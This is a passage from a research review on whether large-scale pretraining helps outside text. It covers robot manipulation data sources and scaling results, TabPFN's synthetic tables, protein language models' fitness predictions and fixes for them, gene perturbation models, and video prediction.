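Eight months later, in April 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model trained on more than half a million hours (about 57 years) of physical interaction data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the company was already recording over 10,000 hours a week in November 2025. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, which is much faster than Goldberg forecast but still far too slow if robots really need that much.

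The two figures measure different things, though. Goldberg counted video combined with a robot's motion commands. Generalist's pretraining hours come from people wearing recording devices, with no robot, so by Goldberg's definition they do not narrow the gap.

The usefulness of an hour of data also depends on what the robot was doing. Ambi Robotics had collected 22 years of real robot data by the time Goldberg wrote, far more than the one-year teleoperated dataset, but its robots had spent that time sorting packages. A model trained on that data would probably not be able to fold laundry.

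There is also no good reason to think that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model. Much of the 100,000 years covers law, history, chemistry and other subjects that a robot can ignore or borrow from a pretrained language model. Children learn to use their hands within a few years. Goldberg's figure is a good measure of how much text and imagery language models have been trained on, but researchers can only find out how much data a robot needs by measuring how its performance changes as the data grows.

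### Cheaper sources of data

Teleoperation records exactly the actions the model has to produce, on the robot that will produce them. But every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. The RAI Institute points out that the operator has to work in a distant space, often without feeling what the robot touches, which makes fast or delicate work difficult. Potter adds that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

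Developers have therefore looked for substitutes. The robotics company behind Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates the main ones as follows.

| Source | Closeness to the robot's hardware | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person video of people | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

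**Handheld grippers** are copies of a robot's gripper that a person holds and uses while cameras record the scene. The person works at the speed of a human arm, and the recording contains movements that a robot with the same gripper could make.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. Another AI model took about two weeks to label all of them with descriptions of how the scene changed in each short segment. Xiaomi then post-trained the model on about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 from its own robots. Post-training adapted the model to robot bodies and to the way people phrase requests, so the two stages had roles similar to those in training a chatbot.

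To measure the effect of pretraining data, Xiaomi's researchers used about 20,000 hours of the gripper data and gave every version of the model the same post-training. They tested the robots on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The robots succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper data, 53% with an eighth of it, and 75% with the full 20,000 hours. The last doubling added six percentage points, so the gains were shrinking but had not stopped.

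**Human video.** Video from cameras that people wear while they work is cheaper than robot data, but it shows a human body instead of a robot's. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Each frame was labelled with estimates of where the wrists and fingertips were. On recordings from a two-handed robot, the error in predicted wrist position fell by about a fifth, but the errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently.

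Human video therefore seems to teach a robot where to reach much better than how to grasp. Yuan and colleagues suggest that differences between human and robot hands, and mistakes in estimating hand movements, keep the robot from learning finer skills. Human video modestly improved success on complete tasks in a simulated kitchen, from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another.

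How developers extract movements from the video may matter as much as the number of hours. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) measured success on three real tasks using two kinds of labels. When the labels were estimates of hand motion, success rose from 55% without human video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% with 5,000 hours. Success kept rising and reached 85% when a separate model inferred more abstract action labels. Each percentage comes from only 60 attempts, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

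Other results differ on how much data is enough. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports improvement with each increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human data made performance worse in small training sets and began to help only at about 1,000 hours. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which 10,000 hours of data from motion-sensing gloves worked better than 2 million hours of web video. If that holds generally, good measurements of movement can make up for having far fewer hours of data.

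**Simulation.** A simulator can record every movement exactly and run day and night. Goldberg considers simulation good enough for training robots to walk or fly, but unreliable for training them to handle objects. Grasping depends on friction and on tiny deformations that are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Simulation still helps. *AutoRSR* (2026) recorded 150 teleoperated demonstrations of each of three tasks and generated 1,000 simulated variations. A policy trained on the 1,000 variations had a success rate within ten percentage points of one trained on the 150 originals. Each simulated episode was much less useful for training than a real one, but it also cost much less to produce.

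Combining simulated and real data can work better than using real data alone. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) introduced 2,500 simulated kitchens and 365 everyday tasks. In a real kitchen, a robot arm trained on 140 real demonstrations succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 79.8% for one that also trained on simulated tasks.

Developers can also combine recordings from many kinds of robots. But operators do the same task in different ways, and some do it badly. If operators grasp a cup by its handle in half the recordings and by its rim in the other half, a model that averages the two may grasp neither.

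Ai and colleagues dealt with this by adding descriptions of the recordings to π0.7's training prompts. These could include a recording's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The prompts also gave the type of command, because some recordings specify joint positions and others specify where the gripper should go. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Failed attempts can therefore serve as examples of what to avoid. In tests on difficult tasks, removing the labels for length, quality and mistakes lowered performance on every task.

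π0.7 could fold a T-shirt on a two-armed robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding. It did about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. The arms were longer and heavier than those in most of the data, and stood in different positions around the table, so copying the recorded movements would not have worked. This is good evidence that skills can pass from one robot to another, at least between robots with two arms and similar grippers.

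### The argument in "Sporks of AGI"

In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues that substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, human video and handheld grippers, limit what a model can learn. He compares these compromises to a spork, which is meant to replace a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

The argument is that training on a substitute for the real robot helps only with behaviour that the substitute can record, that also works on the robot, and that the model treats as the same in both settings. A more capable model is better at distinguishing a simulated kitchen from a real one, or a human hand from a gripper. It can then learn to act differently in each, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over to the robot.

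Developers can try to hide the differences, for example by editing the human hand out of the picture. Levine objects that this deprives the model of information and weakens the ability that makes large models worth using. Someone also has to decide which human movement corresponds to which robot movement, and more data of the same kind will not correct a bad decision. Levine therefore accepts substitutes only as a supplement to a large body of real robot data.

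One reader replied that real data is trivially the best training data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players build most of their skill in drills before they play strong opponents. Another reader suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to recognise them. A third pointed out that a robot hand with fingers is more like a human hand than like a two-fingered gripper, so human video may be the closer match for some robots. Levine answered that quite a few readers had called the essay obvious, and that about half of them meant obviously right and half meant obviously wrong.

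*World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (Jang, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that human experience is the only data source that can grow large enough.

Several experiments support a moderate version of Levine's position. *Motus2* (2026) reports that a model that started from a video generator failed every attempt at five dexterous tasks, even after fine-tuning on them. Pretraining on human video raised its success rate to 51%, and a further stage of robot data raised it to 84%. The survey of robotic hands cites another project in which success was close to zero without robot data, and two human demonstrations were worth about one robot demonstration.

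*Zero-HLM* (2026), by contrast, found that a robot did better on the first task when trained on 800 simulated recordings alone than when 100 real demonstrations were added. With the real demonstrations included, the robot completed the task in 45% of attempts with 400 simulated recordings and 55% with 800. Its developers suspect that the visual difference between real and simulated images interfered. Levine gives a similar explanation for why mixing fails, but would expect the real data to be more useful than the simulated data.

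Each of these percentages comes from 20 attempts, so a difference of two successes means little. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) says that meaningful real-world evaluation remains an obstacle for the whole field.

GEN-1 is the most serious challenge to a strict version of the argument. Generalist pretrained it without robot data, then used about one hour of robot data for each task, and it reached 99% success on some simple tasks. Data from the wearable devices is a better substitute for robot data than ordinary video is, because the devices measure movement well. Still, the result suggests that robot data can be a very small share of the total, at least for simple tasks.

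Levine prefers to get data from robots that already do useful work. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that robots could collect experience and improve once they were competent enough to deploy, and that a narrower job would allow an earlier start. Goldberg recommends the same approach, with conventional engineering to make the first machines reliable. Ambi's 22 years of package sorting show the promise of this approach and also its weakness, which is that a robot with a narrow job collects a limited range of data.

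### Whether scale works as it does for text

A large corpus is worth collecting only if models keep learning from it. Scaling laws gave developers of language models some assurance that their models would.

Generalist trained GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1, on 270,000 hours of recordings. It pretrained versions on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next actions. The error followed a power law,

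L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Under such a law, every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons.

Generalist presented this as the first demonstration of scaling laws in robotics, but Sartor and Thompson (2024) had already estimated such laws from 327 research papers in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. GEN-0 was new in the amount of physical data it used.

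Model size also mattered. Versions of GEN-0 with 1 billion weights stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. Generalist calls this stalling "ossification" and takes it as a sign that physical skill needs a bigger network than people might expect from how easy it feels. Xiaomi's results fit this reasonably well, since its models with about 2, 5 and 10 billion weights succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time. At 20,000 hours of data, however, model size affected prediction error less than the amount of data did.

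A model with lower prediction error is not always a better starting point for post-training. When Generalist trained a model on two types of recording from one supplier, its average error was higher than that of models trained on either type alone, but its generated actions were closer to the recorded ones by another measure. The company finds that models with this combination of scores tend to preserve several different ways of acting, which can help later reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues similarly found that average error was a poor guide to coverage for text.

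Some tasks will also need far more data than others. Assembling watches, for example, may need far more than packing boxes because it requires more precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that in simulated tasks such as inserting a peg, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the number needed for a given success rate grew steeply with the required precision. The logarithm of that number rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the precision setting of the task and c is a constant, so the amount of data needed grows without limit as P approaches c.

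#### GEN-1

Generalist reports these success rates for the three tasks on which it compared GEN-1 with earlier models.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The increase from 64% to 99% turns a demonstration into a machine that a factory can use. The robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help and folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier systems.

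These are the company's own tests of short, repetitive tasks, and Generalist says that some other tasks do not reach these rates. Data alone cannot explain the improvement, because between the two models the company also changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs on the robot. The first two columns are better evidence for pretraining, because the version without pretraining is otherwise the same as GEN-0.

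#### A controlled comparison

*RoboCasa365* isolates the effect of pretraining better. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations of 300 simulated kitchen tasks, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of 50 target tasks, 16 of which were not in the pretraining data. They compared it with a model trained only on the target demonstrations, and tested both in kitchens that did not appear in pretraining.

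| Demonstrations per target task | Target data only | Pretraining, then target data |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 15.1% |
| 50 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| 150 | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| 500 | 43.7% | 51.1% |

With pretraining, 150 demonstrations worked nearly as well as 500 without it. But a robot with pretraining alone succeeded at 41.9% of single-skill tasks and at practically none that required several skills in sequence. A language model can usually do more than this before post-training begins.

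The comparison probably understates the value of pretraining in general, because Nasiriany and colleagues used GR00T N1.5, a robot model that NVIDIA had already pretrained.

Increasing the variety of training data helped more than increasing the amount. With 50 demonstrations per target task, pretraining on human demonstrations of 300 tasks gave a success rate of 40.0%, compared with 34.7% for 50 tasks. Adding 1,615 hours of automatically generated demonstrations to the 300-task data lowered the success rate to 35.9%, which Nasiriany and colleagues attribute to the uneven quality of the generated recordings. Yuan and colleagues also found that human video from several sources worked much better than a similar amount from one source, although a difference in robot data may have contributed.

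#### Learning from one demonstration

In-context learning was among the most surprising results of scaling language models. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports something similar in a robot. The model can take in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. The researchers added a 3 to 12 second recording of a person or robot doing a task to this input, and the robot then attempted the task with no change to the model's weights.

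On ten tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small weight updates based on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. These are also the company's own tests, and all the tasks were short and simple.

The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Robot developers typically use tens of thousands of updates to teach a model a new task, so most of the skill must already have been in the base model, as the coverage premise requires.

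Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 for in-context learning. Generalist suggests that physical work contains many repeated cycles, and that a model trained to predict such work may learn to detect and continue patterns in its input. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, is more cautious about the parallel with text and notes that developers often have to train robot models specifically to use a demonstration this way.

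Skild AI did train its model S1 for this, by describing each task during pretraining only with a video demonstration. For comparison, it trained another version with written instructions instead, using the same data and computation. After 100,000 hours of data, S1 completed 66% of the steps in tasks absent from pretraining, while the version with written instructions completed 9%. People stepped in after failures to let the robot attempt every step, so these figures are not rates of finishing whole tasks.

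Giving S1 one demonstration in its input worked about as well as fine-tuning the version with written instructions on 380 demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations, however, fine-tuning reached 86% and outperformed S1. Scale therefore seems to give robots some of the flexibility it gave language models, and for now the benefit is greatest when there is little data for the new task.

### When a corpus can be generated

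Generated demonstrations made the robot in *RoboCasa365* slightly worse. For some other kinds of prediction, generated data is enough by itself.

TabPFN, a model first developed at the University of Freiburg, predicts missing values in tables. Given a hospital's table of past patients, for example, it can predict whether each new patient will need to return. There is no internet-sized corpus of such tables, because organisations keep most of them private and hardly any two have the same columns.

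Its developers wrote a program to invent tables instead. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, gives each link a random formula, adds noise and produces rows of numbers. It uses some of the variables as input columns and one as the answer. The model is given the answers for some rows and learns to predict them for the others. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 was trained on more than 100 million of these tables and no real ones.

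TabPFN takes a real table as input and makes predictions by in-context learning. On real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, the 2025 version was more accurate than the standard methods. On classification tasks, it needed 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours.

In Bayesian terms, the table-generating program acts as a prior about how tables come about. A model that predicts the missing answers well over millions of generated tables has learned to approximate the predictions of someone who starts from that prior and has seen the given rows. For the model to work on a particular hospital's records, the program only has to generate tables with similar patterns often enough for the model to learn from them, and many real tables contain fairly simple patterns.

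A developer can generate training data when a program can supply realistic problems and correct answers, with errors small enough for the task. The rules of chess meet this standard perfectly. Simulated physics often meets it for a walking robot, but much less often for a robot hand closing on a wet glass. To simulate household work, somebody also has to model the contents of the house. Nobody can write a program that works out from first principles whether an arbitrary protein will work in a living cell, so biologists have to rely on what evolution has produced and laboratories have recorded.

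## Whether predicting biological data teaches how biology works

Proteins are one of the few subjects outside language where the amount of data approaches that of text. According to *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), the company Profluent trained its largest protein model on 1.5 trillion amino acids from a collection of 3.4 billion proteins, which is about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Because the premise about data largely holds for proteins, they are a good test of the premise about the objective, which is that a model needs the wanted skill to predict the data well.

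A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a computer can store it as a string of letters. Their order determines how the chain folds and what it can do. A protein's fitness is how well it performs the function that biologists measure or that nature selects for. Organisms with badly working proteins tend to leave fewer descendants, so most recorded sequences belong to proteins that work. Learning which sequences are probable should therefore help a model predict fitness.

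### How a protein model scores a mutation

ESM2, a widely used family of protein language models from Meta, learns by predicting hidden amino acids in natural proteins. It assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible amino acids at every hidden position. Profluent's ProGen3 learns mainly by predicting the next amino acid in the chain, as a language model predicts the next token in text. Neither is trained on measurements of what proteins do.

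To score a mutation with a model like ESM2, a researcher hides the position where it occurs and compares two probabilities:

score = log[ p(mutant | rest of the protein) / p(original | rest of the protein) ]

Suppose the original amino acid is leucine and the model gives it a probability of 0.40. It gives 0.20 to isoleucine, which is chemically similar, and 0.002 to proline, which puts a kink in the chain. The change to isoleucine scores log(0.20/0.40), or about −0.7. The change to proline scores log(0.002/0.40), or about −5.3, so the model ranks it as far more harmful.

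Biologists can check such rankings with a deep mutational scan, in which they make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, for example by how fast the cells carrying it grow. The usual measure of agreement is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model and the experiment rank the mutations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2025) reports an average of 0.44 over 217 scans for the 650-million-weight version of ESM2. The model therefore learned something about function from sequences alone, so the premise is at least partly true.

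### Why larger models rank mutations worse

Larger protein models are better at predicting amino acids, the task they were trained on, but past a certain size they become worse at ranking mutations, which is what biologists want them for. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three model families. ESM2 with 650 million weights beats the versions with 3 and 15 billion. In the xTrimoPGLM family, the model with 3 billion beats those with 10 and 100 billion, and the ProGen3 models with 1 and 3 billion beat those with 10 and 46 billion.

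Hou and colleagues looked for the cause in 154 deep mutational scans covering 486,932 mutations. They kept only positions where the experimenters had tried all 19 possible replacements. The probabilities of the 20 amino acids add up to one, so the 19 scores at such a position reveal the probability that the model gave to the original:

1 / p(original) = 1 + (sum of exp(score) over the 19 mutations)

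The team could therefore use published scores to recover the likelihood of each original protein. Ranking accuracy followed a bell-shaped curve as this likelihood rose, peaking where the model gave the original amino acids an average probability of about 0.3. ESM2 models of every size did about equally well on proteins near the peak. The larger models were less accurate on average because they gave more proteins a likelihood above this peak.

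The equation also shows why an extreme likelihood spoils the ranking. When the original amino acid's probability rises, the scores of the other 19 have to fall, whether or not the mutations are harmful. Suppose that at one position almost any change breaks the protein, that at another most changes are harmless, and that each model divides the remaining probability equally among the other 19 amino acids.

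| Illustrative model | p(original), vital position | p(original), tolerant position | Score of mutations, vital position | Score of mutations, tolerant position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows too little | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.20 | −5.1 | −1.6 |
| Has nearly memorised the protein | 0.999 | 0.999 | −9.9 | −9.9 |

Only the moderate model separates the two positions. The first rates nearly everything as harmless and the last rates everything as disastrous.

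This happens with PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours. About 20% of its mutations are clearly harmful in experiments. The ESM2 model with 150 million weights reproduced that split, and its scores had correlations of 0.55 with cell growth and 0.46 with the protein's stability. The smallest model, with 8 million weights, scored most mutations near zero, while the largest, with 15 billion, gave nearly all the original amino acids probabilities close to one. Both had correlations below 0.3.

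Hou and colleagues separately tested how well models identify which positions are sensitive and how well they identify which replacement is worst at a given position. The bell-shaped curve appeared only in the first test. At a single position, the ranking of replacements was better when the original had a higher probability, although every model ranked them poorly, with average correlations below 0.3.

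The likelihood a model assigns to a protein depends partly on factors unrelated to biology. The five ESM1v models have the same design and training data and differ only in the random numbers used in training. One assigned the amino acids of a protein called Mafg an average probability of about 0.33, and another assigned them about 0.10.

Most of this evidence is correlational, since Hou and colleagues could not change a protein's likelihood while holding everything else fixed. Gordon and colleagues, who had found the same rise and fall in an earlier analysis, came closer by fine-tuning ESM2 for each of the 217 scans on up to 1,000 natural relatives of the protein, which raises its likelihood. Predictions improved for proteins that had started with a low likelihood and got worse for those where it was already high. Fine-tuning for every protein lowered the average correlation from 0.44 to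 0.40. Fine-tuning only where the average probability was below about 0.25 raised it to 0.46. They chose that cut-off using the same scans, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, but the opposite effects at low and high likelihood fit the bell-shaped curve.

Viral proteins fit this pattern too. They are rare in the databases, even before any developer removes hazardous ones, and models give them low likelihoods. Larger models do predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins better, which Hou and colleagues attribute to the likelihoods of these proteins still being below the level where prediction peaks.

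### Ancestry, and which species people sequenced

Adding training data improves protein language models no more reliably than adding weights does. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 small models of the same design, each trained on the protein database UniRef100 as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy went up and down from year to year, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The paper concludes that the models have not reached saturation, the point where further data stops making a difference. That is a reasonable reading, but the next billion sequences could still make the model worse.

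Whether a protein appears in a database depends on its fitness, but also on its ancestry and on what people choose to sequence. Mouse and rat proteins share many amino acids because they inherited them from a common ancestor, including at positions where a different amino acid would have worked equally well. Biologists have studied some bacteria thousands of times and most others never. A model that predicts the database therefore has to learn how species are related and which ones biologists choose to study, as well as what makes a protein work.

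*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* describes one consequence, which is that models can give proteins from some species systematically higher likelihoods than the same proteins from other species. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were used to design proteins for a poorly represented species, and the designs often drifted towards the versions from well-represented ones. They also estimated how much individual training sequences affected the likelihood of four familiar proteins, and found that a few close relatives had by far the largest influence.

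A small model has little room for such detail, so it has to rely on patterns that many proteins share, and many of these come from folding and function. A larger model can learn the detail as well, and one explanation for why large models fail is that they describe the database too well. Hou and colleagues partly disagree, because in that case a large model's likelihoods should closely match the patterns among a protein's relatives. They compared the general models with simpler ones, each built from a single family of related proteins, and found little or no agreement about which whole proteins were likely. Large models seem to memorise some proteins and neglect others, and nobody has fully explained why.

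The simpler models do surprisingly well. Counting how often each amino acid appears at each position among a protein's relatives gives a correlation of about 0.36. EVE, a more elaborate model trained separately for each protein family, averages 0.45 in Gordon and colleagues' comparison, slightly ahead of the best ESM2 model before fine-tuning. A comparable result in text would be a model trained only on sonnets judging sonnets better than one trained on the whole internet. Neither the counting method nor EVE has a bell-shaped curve.

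Still, likelihood is an imperfect guide to quality in text too. Hou and colleagues note that researchers have found a similar curve there, with people preferring moderately likely sentences to the ones a model rates as most likely. Chatbot developers deal with this mismatch in post-training, and biologists have tried the equivalent.

### Repairs with and without measurements

*From Likelihood to Fitness* (Pugh, Nuñez-Valencia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Likelihood-Fitness Bridging, a fix that leaves the model unchanged and averages its scores over sequences that face similar selective pressures, such as versions of one protein from different species. A mutation's score in the human version reflects both the protein's functional requirements and accidents of human ancestry. The mouse and chicken versions have roughly the same requirements but different accidents, so the accidents tend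 to cancel in the average. The mathematical justification assumes that each lineage drifts at random while selection pulls it back towards an optimum, but the method also seems to help in cases that don't fit this assumption.

The method improved predictions for models of all sizes and removed the plateau, so the largest models became the most accurate. This is the best evidence for the recipe, because the method uses no laboratory measurements and no retraining. The large models must already have learned more about function than the small ones, but the usual score did not show this. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) also challenges the view that models trained only on sequences are inherently limited, and adapts them by having several ESM models learn from one another.

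The other repairs do use measurements. *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* trained ESM2 with DPO, the method of training on preference pairs, to produce StableESM. The preferences come from more than a million measurements of stability, or how firmly a protein holds its folded shape, in 1,000 protein domains. After this training, larger models again predicted the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. The improvement extended to protein families that were not in the measurements. The paper also used StableESM to redesign an enzyme unlike those it had trained on. In the laboratory, the new versions worked as well as the natural one or better across a range of temperatures.

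Its developers compare this to the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The procedure is similar, but the InstructGPT team used about 33,000 ranked prompts to influence answers on almost any subject, whereas StableESM needed a million measurements of a single physical property. A very stable protein may also be useless, so a project focused on catalysis or binding needs other data.

Such data is usually scarce. *g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) used sets of 76 to 474 measured variants, which the researchers describe as typical of protein engineering. Every two variants with different measurements make a preference pair, so 474 variants can give up to 112,101 pairs, many of them redundant. The method keeps mainly pairs of similar variants, for the same reason that chatbot developers compare two answers to the same question. It trained the model 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast as ordinary DPO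 with no detectable loss of quality. After training with either method, the model ranked variants better than it had before it was trained on any measurements.

ProGen3 gives evidence about both stages. The version with 46 billion weights generated 59% more distinct kinds of protein than the one with 3 billion, and regularly produced members of families that the smaller models did not produce. In laboratory tests, cells generally made the generated proteins in amounts comparable to natural ones. When Profluent post-trained the 46-billion-weight model on a limited amount of laboratory data, the correlation between its predictions and measured fitness rose from 0.33 to 0.67. According to *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, the paper on the model, larger versions improved more with this post-training.

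So the largest ProGen3 model ranked mutations worse than the smaller ones did before post-training, but was a better starting point for post-training. Chen and colleagues' work on text suggests why. A protein model that can produce a wider range of working proteins has better coverage, even if its raw likelihoods rank them poorly.

Sceptics can reply that the results come from the measurements used in fine-tuning. *Structure-Aware Language Models Trained on Ultra-Mega-Scale Metagenomic Data...* reports measuring the stability of 2 million sequences and fine-tuning two existing models on the data, which gave a correlation of 0.87. With that many measurements, pretraining may have contributed little.

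The best of the 14 models in Spinner and colleagues' experiments reached an average correlation of 0.38 without any measurements from the scans. A simple regression on the model's internal representation reached 0.52 when given 10% of the measurements from each scan, and about 0.68 with 80%. A regression that used only a list of the amino acids at each position, with no pretrained model, did better than the pretrained representations until a large share of the measurements was available.

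This result understates the value of pretraining because the test was easy. A random tenth of the mutations usually includes some at most positions, so the regression could learn from one mutation at position 80 that the position is sensitive, then apply that to the other mutations there. When the team tested only on positions with no measurements, the version without pretraining scored nearly zero, while the pretrained representations still made useful predictions. Pretraining lets the model use measurements from some parts of a protein to make predictions about parts nobody has tested. But pretraining on the 2024 database instead of the 2011 one made no consistent difference.

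The same study tested predictions for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria resist penicillin. Predictions from sequences alone improved over the years from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. A regression trained on a single laboratory experiment reached about 0.6 straight away, matching about a decade of sequence collection. However, the comparison gives the experiment an advantage, because the later scans used for testing covered nearly the same mutations.

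On balance, the repairs support the two-stage recipe for proteins but weaken the idea that prediction alone teaches biology. Pretraining supplies knowledge that applies to many proteins, and training on measurements picks out the part that matters for the job. How much pretraining helps also depends on how close the job is to what evolution selected for. Among the kinds of experiment that Spinner and colleagues examined, predictions improved most consistently over the years for the growth and survival of whole organisms. An enzyme for a factory tank is further from anything that natural selection favored, so its designer will depend more on measurements.

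### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

The problem is harder for models of cells. Most cells in a body carry the same genes but use them to different degrees, and biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. Developers have pretrained models such as scGPT and Geneformer on these measurements, hoping they would learn how genes affect one another. A model that had learned this could predict what happens to a cell when researchers switch a gene off, which would help in the search for drugs.

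Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such models and two other deep learning systems. Their first dataset came from human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the effects of the other half. For comparison, the team used a formula with nothing to learn:

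prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells

If raising gene A's activity increases a third gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B's increases it by 0.5, the formula predicts that raising both will increase it by 1.5. All seven systems had substantially larger errors than this formula did.

The formula does well partly because genes mostly act independently in this data. The team found interactions, where the combined effect differed from the sum, in about 4% of cases. A better model would be useful for these cases, which the formula misses, but none of the deep learning systems was better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells. For most genes, scGPT's predictions were the same whichever gene the experimenters had altered.

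In another test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average result of the training experiments. The team had invited the models' developers to check its code, so misuse of the models is a less likely explanation for the poor results. The test used only four datasets, though, all from cancer cells.

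A linear model that had learned about the genes from the same kind of experiment in a different cell type consistently beat the other approaches. Pretraining on records of untreated cells was only slightly better than starting from random numbers. This is what one would expect if the problem lies in the training objective. Two genes may be active together because the first controls the second, or because a third controls both. A model can predict untreated cells well without distinguishing between these cases, but the difference determines what happens when someone switches off the first gene.

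Later work has weakened the result but not overturned it. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the result to how error was measured. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so predicting the average can give a low error while missing everything of interest. Across 14 datasets, deep learning models beat the average and linear baselines on measures that gave more weight to the genes that matter or compared rankings, and they sometimes beat the additive formula.

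Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, compared more than 600 models. On the leukaemia dataset, they saw much the same pattern as the sceptics had. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four cell types, the choice of model mattered a great deal. To predict the effect of altering a gene, they used the measured effects of altering the genes that each model represented most similarly. In one cell type, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error.

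That model used a network of known interactions between proteins and had not learned from cells. The ten best representations all came from what biologists already knew, including networks like this one and written descriptions of what each gene does. Some models pretrained on cells, including scGPT, clearly beat a simple statistical summary of the same sort of data, and larger ones tended to do better, so predicting cells does teach something. Cole and colleagues work at GenBio AI, which develops such models, and this makes their finding that other sources did better somewhat more credible.

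Researchers still disagree, and a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that "the jury is still out". *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models* finds that pretrained models often beat simpler methods across 17 datasets, but that models that predict a cell's overall state well tend to miss the specific effects of the altered gene, and vice versa. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports that pretrained representations keep little information about the effects of altering genes. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, a method with no neural network performed comparably to neural networks on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

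Poor results are harder to blame on the choice of error measure when the test reverses the problem. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models had to use the changes in a cell of an unfamiliar type to identify which gene had been altered. Models built to predict the effects of altering a gene, including scGPT, did little better than chance.

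## What models learn from predicting video

Video, like protein sequences, is plentiful enough for a fair test of the premise about the objective. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), developers pretrained the model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. Video also shows much that text leaves out, such as how a glass falls or cloth creases. A model should therefore have to learn how the world works to predict the next frame well.

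So far, predicting the next word has been far more productive than predicting video. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

### Levine's explanation

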